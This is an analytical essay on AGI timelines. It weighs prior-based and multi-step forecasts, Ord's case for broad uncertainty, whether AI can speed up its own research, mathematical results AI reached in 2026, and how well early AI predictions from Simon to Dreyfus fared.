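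Doubling the number of researchers probably doesn't double the rate of new ideas. Davidson cites evidence that twentieth-century research fields needed exponentially more researchers to keep progress steady. He therefore assumes that each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far has the same chance of producing AGI. On this assumption, λ is constant for a field that grows at a steady percentage rate, and the faster the growth, the higher λ is. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, while the US research workforce as a whole had grown by about 4% a year. Adjusting for AI's faster growth alone raised Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

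If the estimate of λ comes from other sciences, the faster growth of AI research would make λ about two and a half times as high. An estimate from AI's own past already includes most of that growth, and λ would fall if hiring levelled off. These adjustments don't account for AI systems that do research themselves, which could raise λ far more than hiring does.

Davidson's final estimate averages versions based on years, researchers and computing power, with some weight on AGI being impossible. It gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), puts the median after 2100. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop to 4.6%.

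But this is a prior, a starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at what AI can do. Davidson says some people will think it leaves out the most important evidence. A forecaster might have stayed fairly close to it in 2021, but one in 2026 who knows that AI is proving long-open theorems has much more reason to move away from it.

### Ten steps that multiply to 0.4%

A rival method breaks the path to AGI into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, set a high threshold: AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

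| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
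| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Readers objected that the steps are correlated. For example, cheap AI and a vast supply of chips tend to come together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the steps are "massively correlated" but replied that their figures already allow for this. Their 46% for chips and power is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and would otherwise be much lower. In principle this fully answers the objection, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct however closely the steps are linked.

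In practice people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps succeeded. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who passes four such stages was probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Similarly, if human-level algorithms have been invented and are cheap to run, AI progress was probably easier than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, and the robots may be easier to build too.

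The objection about missing routes is more damaging. In the discussion of the paper, a critic named Paul compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random numbers will be above average, and answering 1 in 32 because each of the five would have to be above average. The true answer is 1 in 2, since a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, better algorithms need fewer chips, and more capable AI can manage with worse robots. Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional, but this doesn't answer the objection. Multiplication gives the right answer only if every step is necessary, and several of these are helpful but not necessary. Sanders and Paul agreed that their most important disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself.

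A forecaster who hesitates to go above 80% or 90% on any step can make almost anything look unlikely if there are enough steps. The same caution applies to the four premises of the case for long timelines. Correcting for this raises the 0.4% estimate but still leaves it low. If the first two steps keep their 60% and 40% and the other eight all rise to 90%, the result is about 10%.

The paper is a poor guide to how long breakthroughs take, because most of its pessimism is about costs, robots, factories and disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that the algorithms would exist by 2043 at 60%. The waiting-time model gives about the same figure over twenty years if two breakthroughs are missing and one arrives per decade on average. In a later discussion, Sanders agreed that AGI by 2043 is much likelier than transformative AGI by 2043. He pointed out that the paper gives transformative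 AGI a 41% chance by 2100, and offered an offhand guess of 3% by 2053.

### Ord's case for breadth

These methods disagree so much that no single date can represent them. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord draws a similar lesson from experts' forecasts. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives such AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years.

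Ord's first reason is that well-informed people still disagree after years of taking each other's evidence seriously. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally capable people seldom understand the matter better, although an equal should understand it better half the time. The experts also come from different fields, so nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence. His second reason is that most of these experts are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading estimates, every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years. In Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers, the combined forecasts ran from years to centuries, and the dates moved about 30% closer between 2022 and 2023.

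Ord's first reason would be stronger if experts reached their views independently. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism about short timelines in 2025, followed in early 2026 by many experts suddenly predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent. People who change their minds together are probably responding to the same news, and they could all be wrong at once. This is a reason to make a forecast even broader than the range of current opinion and not to put much trust in 2038 as the middle.

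The waiting-time model gives a similarly wide range without relying on expert opinion. Suppose we keep the pessimist's 30% credence that no breakthrough is needed and divide the other 70% equally between three rates: one breakthrough every four years, one every ten and one every forty. If three ideas are missing in that 70%, the median is about 20 years and the 80% interval runs from about 4 to 120 years. The early end comes mostly from the chance that nothing is missing, and the late end almost entirely from the slowest rate. Ord's median is earlier, at about 12 years, but the two intervals are nearly the same.

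Ord thinks that reducing such a distribution to one number is bad for planning, and that waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is no better, because it probably won't until the events are about to happen. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a median of 2030 but gives a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

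## Could AI make the breakthroughs itself?

The waiting times calculated so far hold only if the fourth premise is true and people still limit how fast new ideas arrive. AI already does part of AI research, so whether the estimates hold depends on how much of the research people still do and whether AI can do that too.

### The feedback loop

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the whole research community at everything. It would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that the process might start sooner, with a program that was good only at improving its own code.

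In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord contrasts both versions with the one AI companies now have in mind, in which thousands of people and AI systems build the next model together and AI's share of the work grows with each generation. AI's contribution was small at first. A Google DeepMind system found a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, which Ord guesses might make the next chips a thousandth faster. AI now also writes a lot of the code for its successors.

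The loop could in principle produce growth faster than exponential, because better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a mostly Google DeepMind team, point out that something always slows such growth eventually. Nobody knows when that would happen here, since the automation of AI research has only just begun. Ord reports that Tom Davidson, who has modelled the loop in detail, thinks the most likely outcome is about five years' progress in one year, followed by a levelling off, though Ord calls the five-year figure guesswork. If research then returned to its old pace, that year would shorten a thirty-year wait by only four years.

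### Why the slowest part matters most

Computer designers use Amdahl's law to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine. It applies equally well to research. If AI does a share s of the work f times as fast and leaves the rest as it was, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

1/((1 − s) + s/f)

Suppose that AI does its share 20 times as fast, and that AGI needs three more breakthroughs, which people alone would make at an average rate of one a decade:

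| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Mean wait | Chance of all three within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 years | 8% |
| 60% | 2.3 | 13 years | 41% |
| 80% | 4.2 | 7 years | 79% |
| 95% | 10.3 | 3 years | Over 99% |

Making AI even faster at the tasks it already does adds little. If 60% of the work took no time, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2.3 to 2.5, and the wait would still be 12 years. Ord likewise says that instantaneous programming "may not actually change the timelines all that much".

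If the share rose steadily from 60% to 95% over ten years instead of staying fixed, the thirty years of work would take about eight years.

Even a small speed-up in research would considerably weaken the argument for long timelines. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), the technology writer Steve Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AI doubles the pace of the people looking for breakthroughs. If AI does its share of the work 20 times faster, it would have to take over about half of the work to achieve this. Doubling the pace would raise the chance of three breakthroughs within ten years from 8% to 32%, and cut the median wait from 27 years to 13. For the median to stay above twenty years, AI could speed up no more than about a quarter of the work, or about 60% if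 five breakthroughs are missing.

Amdahl's law assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the rest of the work takes as long as it did before. In Newman's fast scenario, people still have to supply the creativity, but AI lets them run so many experiments that they stumble on discoveries, which partly replaces the need for insight. But if Ege Erdil is right that computing power limits experiments, the time spent waiting for chips belongs to the share that AI can't speed up.

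### Is research more than hill-climbing?

Hill-climbing means making a small change to a system, keeping it if the results improve, and repeating. AI can already do much of this. If progress towards AGI consists mainly of hill-climbing and programming, s is close to 1 and the wait could be short.

Ord doubts that AI's ability to program means it can make research breakthroughs. A programmer knows what the program should do and has to write it, whereas a researcher often doesn't know what change to the basic design would solve a long-standing problem. 80,000 Hours' summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), gives two examples of the kind of idea Ord means: connectionism, the theory behind all of deep learning that intelligence can arise from networks of simple connected units, and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. Ord sees little evidence that AI can produce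 ideas like these, and so thinks an explosion in AI capabilities is unlikely, though credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in the field.

Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that seems to favour hill-climbing. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, largely through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This shows that small improvements reduce the computing power needed for known abilities, but it doesn't show that they produce new ones.

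Connectionism also sets a very high standard for originality. The transformer was mostly a new arrangement of existing parts, and it still changed the field. If the missing ideas are more like the transformer than like connectionism, an AI system would need much less originality to find them.

### Einstein's jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are missing a whole type of reasoning. He uses a classification from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

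- Deduction applies a rule to a case and works out the result.
- Induction looks at many cases and their results, and finds a rule that fits them.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and invents something that would explain it, which may be a new rule.

In Zahavy's view language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had one known failure, a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce, and it might well have explained the drift with an extra planet rather than curved space. Einstein instead imagined what acceleration would feel like, and realised that it mimics gravity.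 Zahavy thinks that a current model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if someone gave it Einstein's starting assumptions. He thinks AI would need a world model in which to run such thought experiments before it could find those assumptions itself.

Several replies appeared within months. According to *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), Farmer disputes that abduction requires a real or simulated body, and Gangloff argues that the jump involves several abilities that researchers should test separately. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Co-Scientist, an AI system for generating hypotheses, has made predictions that laboratories later confirmed. Forming a hypothesis about a drug is a smaller step than rethinking space and time, but Peirce's definition of abduction covers both.

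Zahavy's example also differs from AI research in that physicists in 1907 had hardly any errors to explain, while AI researchers have plenty. Users see a model fail every day if it can't remember yesterday's correction, and researchers can test a proposed remedy by training a model. Even if general relativity shows that some discoveries need a leap without data, it doesn't follow that AGI needs one.

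### What AI and people each did in 2026

Mathematics offers the best evidence on whether AI can have ideas, because it is usually clear what people already knew. Zahavy extends his claim to mathematics. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) quotes him as saying that the jump there takes place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems".

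The race for complicated elliptic curves is the clearest case of AI speeding up a human idea. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how abundant its fractional solutions are. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that the last human advance had taken 18 years. Anthropic's AI, Claude, then beat the record within days by finding curves of rank at least 30 and 31, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. In October theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, announced that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a rank of at least 32. But the AI-assisted searches all relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* headlined its November report "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits".

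On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that show how much AI can do with very little guidance. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch, which also reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the unreleased model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on about one in eleven. People chose the problems, and the model did the rest of the work. The problems were existing questions, and with so many, the results surely include both routine applications of known methods and cleverer work.

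The origin of a method can be hard to establish. When OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using on a related problem. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied the allegations.

In theoretical computer science, AI overturned two assumptions that specialists had long relied on. Under the 3SUM hypothesis, the time needed to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero grows roughly as the square of the list's length. Under the APSP hypothesis, the time needed to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network grows roughly as the cube of the number of points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams,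 October 2026) refuted both, lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, if nothing else about the method changes. The proof required a method that specialists had missed, but it answered questions they had already stated exactly.

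People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November after months of work with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account of who did what. The proof developed from an argument that the mathematician Stepanov had used to settle a similar question in an easier setting. Part of that argument had no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the corresponding full version. Those ideas led them to try chaining together many copies of a known construction, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Alpöge says that Claude made dozens of such contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish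 line".

It is unclear whether the proof contains a new concept. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses the human guidance and says he has heard of no new techniques or concepts so far. Alpöge, however, describes one of his two starting ideas as "new and shocking". In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That suggests a new combination of old ideas. But the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas, so a new concept may still turn up.

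The invariant subspace problem had the opposite sort of solution, a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on December 2 with Claude as its author. The problem concerns operators, which map each point of a space to another, on a kind of space with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved operator must map some smaller part of the space, called a subspace, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article on the Spanish site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. Five pages is too short for a large new theory, but finding the right construction after so many people had failed surely counts as having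 an idea.

An earlier result bears more directly on originality. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee asked a research version of Claude in August to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but made unexpected progress on a related problem. Under the hypothesis, certain solutions of an equation, the zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2% by building on earlier research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* quoted the mathematician James Maynard as saying that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that the paper seemed to provide one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Axios, in *AI is changing math* (2026), that AI was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research,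 as opposed to just solving specific problems".

Ord's main challenge has not been answered. He considers proving theorems a lesser achievement than choosing good questions or founding new branches of mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. None of the 2026 results founded a branch, and people had posed nearly all of the questions. Ord allows that AI may soon do both. He also points out that calculators and algebra software took over much of mathematicians' work without making them redundant.

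Zahavy can likewise reply that a proof, however surprising, only deduces consequences from accepted axioms. This defence is fair, but it makes his conclusion less useful to someone who expects AGI to take a long time. If deduction includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, it includes a lot that most people would call having ideas, and AGI may need ideas of that kind.

### Does it carry over to AI research?

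Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Marcus thinks mathematics is a special case. The proof depended on Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and nothing comparable exists in biology or business.

AI research lies between mathematics and business in how easily AI can practise it. Developers can score a new training method, so they can reward an AI system for finding a better one, which they can't easily do for founding a branch of mathematics. But a computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation, while testing a training method may take weeks on expensive chips, and a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. It is therefore harder to give AI the huge number of attempts that made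 it good at proofs, though still much easier than giving it that many attempts at running a café.

The Riemann proof also gives some reason to expect the human part of research to speed up. Alpöge's timeline of the advances leading to it runs from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to November 16. A mathematician still chose the direction, but with AI results to build on and immediate answers to his suggestions, he needed about six weeks for the last stretch. The time taken by the part of research that AI doesn't do may therefore shrink too, whereas Amdahl's law assumes it stays fixed.

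### Newman's indicators

Newman wanted signs that the public could use to tell the slow scenario from the fast one. He considered the most important to be how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories would be able to see it. Most of his other indicators now have at least a partial answer:

| Indicator from early 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving and become superhuman on very hard tests | Yes, in mathematics |
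| The same training works where answers aren't clearly right or wrong | Not clearly |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Partly; Ord still expects a blatant error in every hour of conversation |
| Agents handle tasks lasting many hours | Yes, in programming; patchily elsewhere |
| AI adapts to a workplace as a new employee would | Rarely |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Yes |
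| At least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models | Hard to tell from outside |

AI's clearest successes mostly show that it can carry out people's ideas faster. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention that AI helped move Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, but somebody had already decided what the program should do. The closest signs that AI can have ideas itself would be success on problems with no clearly right answer and a steady supply of breakthroughs. Neither has clearly appeared. Newman thought AGI within three or four years would need both, along with breakthroughs in continual learning and in letting AI keep and revise its own notes. Developers have made good progress on notes but much less on continual learning.

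Even a breakthrough every year wouldn't show that AI can make them itself, because people might have supplied the ideas. A training method that an AI system devised without anyone suggesting the approach, and that rival laboratories then adopted, would be better evidence against the fourth premise. Proponents of long timelines can reasonably say that the theorems of 2026 fall short of this. But their argument needs more than a role for human originality. If three breakthroughs are missing and people alone would make one a decade, AI must remain unable to speed up about three-quarters of the work for the median arrival date for AGI to stay twenty years away, which is hard to believe after the results of 2026.

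## How did forecasts that called for breakthroughs fare before deep learning?

The argument from missing breakthroughs is nearly as old as AI research. Sceptics were making versions of it in the early 1960s, half a century before deep networks came to dominate the field, so there has been plenty of time to check their forecasts.

### What the optimists really said

The best-known forecasts of that period were optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and computers would write music that critics admired. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

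Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these forecasts to their original sources for Open Philanthropy and found that later writers had exaggerated some of them. Simon wrote in 1960, in his most quoted line, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he listed work that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because their comparative advantage would be greatest there. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. The context softens Simon's forecast about jobs more than his claim about ability, because people can have a comparative advantage in a task that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even larger in other tasks.

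The other correction concerns a forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, another researcher the reporter had spent time with, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot called Shakey as fit to roam the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", which was still wrong by decades.

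### Shannon and McCarthy ask for new ideas

Claude Shannon, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, was much more cautious than Simon or Minsky. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might take a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components did the work together. He expected engineers to have the necessary hardware within a decade, but he thought the design might need "very penetrating insights". Two years later he wrote that, without a breakthrough in the study of the brain, he expected no spectacular results from imitation nerve networks for a decade or two.

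Shannon's forecast probably holds up best of the early ones, because he described what was missing. Modern neural networks spread each function over many components, as he described. He was wrong about two details. The networks run as programs on ordinary digital computers, and backpropagation, the training method that made them useful, didn't depend on a discovery about the brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, who co-led the Dartmouth workshop, founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But by 1977 McCarthy was telling a reporter that AI would need "conceptual breakthroughs". He said it called for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and he thought it would take five to 500 years. His view is close to the modern argument for long timelines.

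A range of five to 500 years rules out almost nothing. AGI in either 1985 or 2450 would have fitted it. Whether the range amounts to a long timeline depends on how likely the different dates are, and McCarthy's answer to the reporter is consistent with very different views on that. If he thought every year in the range equally likely, his median was about 2230, and he gave AGI only about a 9% chance of arriving by 2026. If he thought each doubling of the wait equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years was as probable as 250 to 500, his median was 2027 and the chance by 2026 was about one half.

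In slides for a talk 27 years later, McCarthy (2004) gave the same range: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Repeating it may have been reasonable, because in the simple waiting-time model the expected wait doesn't shorten as years pass without a breakthrough.

McCarthy also claimed in the slides that neither a thousandfold increase in computer speed nor bigger neural networks would be enough. Eight years later a large neural network won the ImageNet contest, and bigger networks on faster computers have produced much of the progress since. McCarthy might have replied that the transformer and large-scale reinforcement learning were new ideas too. He had also accepted that imitating biology should work eventually, if researchers took a more general approach. But he put his own hopes in logic and gave no hint that neural networks would soon overtake it.

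### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

Famous researchers may not be typical, so a survey from the period is useful. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human.

| Expected wait in 1972 | Share | Dates | Result by December 2026 |
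|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Not wrong so far |

More than half of the forecasters expected human-level AI too soon. The remaining 42% were right that it would take more than fifty years, but their answer was easy to get right because it had no latest date. It counts as correct whether they expected AI in 2030 or in 2500.

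Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the group was not especially optimistic. Its median was fifty years, longer than in almost any survey over the following four decades, when medians of thirty to forty years were usual. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, so people who expected AGI in 35 years may have chosen fifty. The median date was therefore 2022, or perhaps somewhat earlier. If Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI reached AGI in September 2026, the median was about four years too early. That would be remarkable for a forecast made in 1972, but hard to distinguish from luck, because this is one coarse poll and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said very little about its methods.

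Michie's respondents didn't give reasons for their dates, so we can't assume that all of the 42% believed breakthroughs were missing. Some may have thought only that computers were too slow. Michie wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. He named inductive generalisation, or working out a general rule from examples, as the ability researchers understood least. This was a good choice, because neural networks later succeeded by learning from examples. He also thought that a trip to the tobacconist and back, the kind of errand robots still struggle with, was much harder to program than a flight to the Moon, because a stair might be blocked or a door locked.

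The poll also asked about the risk of machines ultimately taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it was negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In June 1972, ten men from the field and related industries had met at Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss such threats, according to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*.

### Dreyfus and the digital computer

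The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed early case against rapid progress. His brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND, which hired Dreyfus through him to assess its new AI programme (Brey 2001). The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965), attacked the programme's leading researchers, Simon and Allen Newell.

In every branch of the field, Dreyfus saw an early success followed by bold predictions and then unexpected difficulties. Newell and Simon's chess program, for example, lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. That same year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Machine translation was still poor after government agencies had spent about $16 million on it.

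Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common source, because people use three abilities that a digital computer lacks:

- **Keeping endless facts at the edge of awareness.** Someone betting on a horse may learn that it is allergic to goldenrod, or that its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes miss the one that mattered.
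- **Telling the essential from the inessential.** To plan, a program must know which facts are important. If a second program chooses them, it needs a way to choose too, and so on without end.
- **Tolerating ambiguity.** The meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words. A computer that has to settle each word before the next one goes round in a circle.

From this he worked out which tasks computers would be able to do:

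| Kind of task | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Translating word by word from a dictionary | Programmable | Computers could already do it |
| Simple formal | Draughts, reading typed pages | Programmable | Computers mastered it |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, hard theorems | Possible only to a small extent | Computers beat the best players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016; AI now proves long-open conjectures |
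| Non-formal | Translating natural language, solving riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Impossible for digital computers | Neural networks on digital computers do all of it |

Dreyfus's forecast looked very good for twenty or thirty years. A year after he wrote, a US advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government cancelled its funding for such work. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found Dreyfus "astoundingly prescient" in predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguity, and judged that he was often right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser began his study expecting to side with Dreyfus's critics but reached much the same opinion of him.

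Dreyfus wrongly treated difficulties as limits. He wrote that there was "a boundary to possible progress", and that significant advances in the last two kinds of task would require an entirely different sort of computer, whose only prototype was the brain. He also concluded that because chess programs have to ignore some lines of play, there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Armstrong and colleagues point out that by 2014 digital computers were beating everyone at chess and translating most passages well enough to be understood.

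How well Dreyfus's argument holds up depends heavily on what he meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser reads him as often meaning one that runs the rule-based programs of the time, in which programmers spell out every fact and rule. On that reading, most of his argument holds up. Armstrong and colleagues read the 1965 paper literally and give no weight to his later statement that he had never called AI impossible. Their reading fits the paper better, because Dreyfus called for a different sort of machine rather than different programs.

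In his argument about ambiguity, Dreyfus noticed a real problem but wrongly assumed that it had no digital solution. A rule-based program does have to settle the meanings of words one at a time. A modern language model instead represents each word by a list of numbers and revises all the lists together, layer after layer, using the surrounding words. No word needs a final meaning before the others, so the circle doesn't arise, and the calculation runs on digital chips. Seymour Papert of MIT complained in a hostile rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed. His objection was sound, though Papert and his colleagues didn't have the algorithm either.

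Deep Blue won at chess mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, a method that researchers already knew in 1965 but lacked the computing power to use well. Chess and translation had both looked blocked at the time, but chess mostly needed faster machines, whereas translation needed a new way of learning. Dreyfus was at least right that translation was harder than chess. He was wrong to think difficult theorems were more open to computers than translation, since computers mastered translation first.

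Armstrong and colleagues conclude that people in 1965 had good grounds to trust the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus, but that this would have been a mistake. The organisers were the best experts available and had a carefully divided research plan, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the researchers of 1965 should have been less certain and should have watched whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued. They don't recommend believing outsiders, who are usually wrong.

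### An idea that was already there

Enthusiasm for AI rose again in the early 1980s with expert systems, which applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. Few researchers thought these would lead to human-level AI soon. In 1984 *Fortune* magazine reported that Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank considered expert systems largely twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They said significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. At a panel that year, senior researchers used the phrase "AI winter" to warn that excessive expectations could end in disaster, and a slump followed within a few years.

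Minsky and Schank were right that something was missing, but wrong about where it would come from. Backpropagation caught on two years later and let neural networks learn to do things that nobody knew how to program. Minsky had earlier helped turn researchers away from neural networks. In 1969 he and Papert proved that simple ones had severe limits, and funding for the field almost disappeared.

Even after 1986, it took about 25 years of faster chips and larger datasets before most of the field saw how much backpropagation could do. Until then, people waiting for a breakthrough had no way of knowing that one had already happened. McCarthy was still dismissing bigger neural networks in 2004. This makes it hard to count the breakthroughs still missing today, because one or more of them may already be described in an old paper that nobody has had enough computing power to test properly.

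### Do experts forecast better than laypeople?

People often say that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Predicted waits of 16 to 25 years were the most common, appearing in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

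They also found that only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan, which contradicts the suspicion that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Their finding that experts seemed to forecast no differently from laypeople attracted the most attention.

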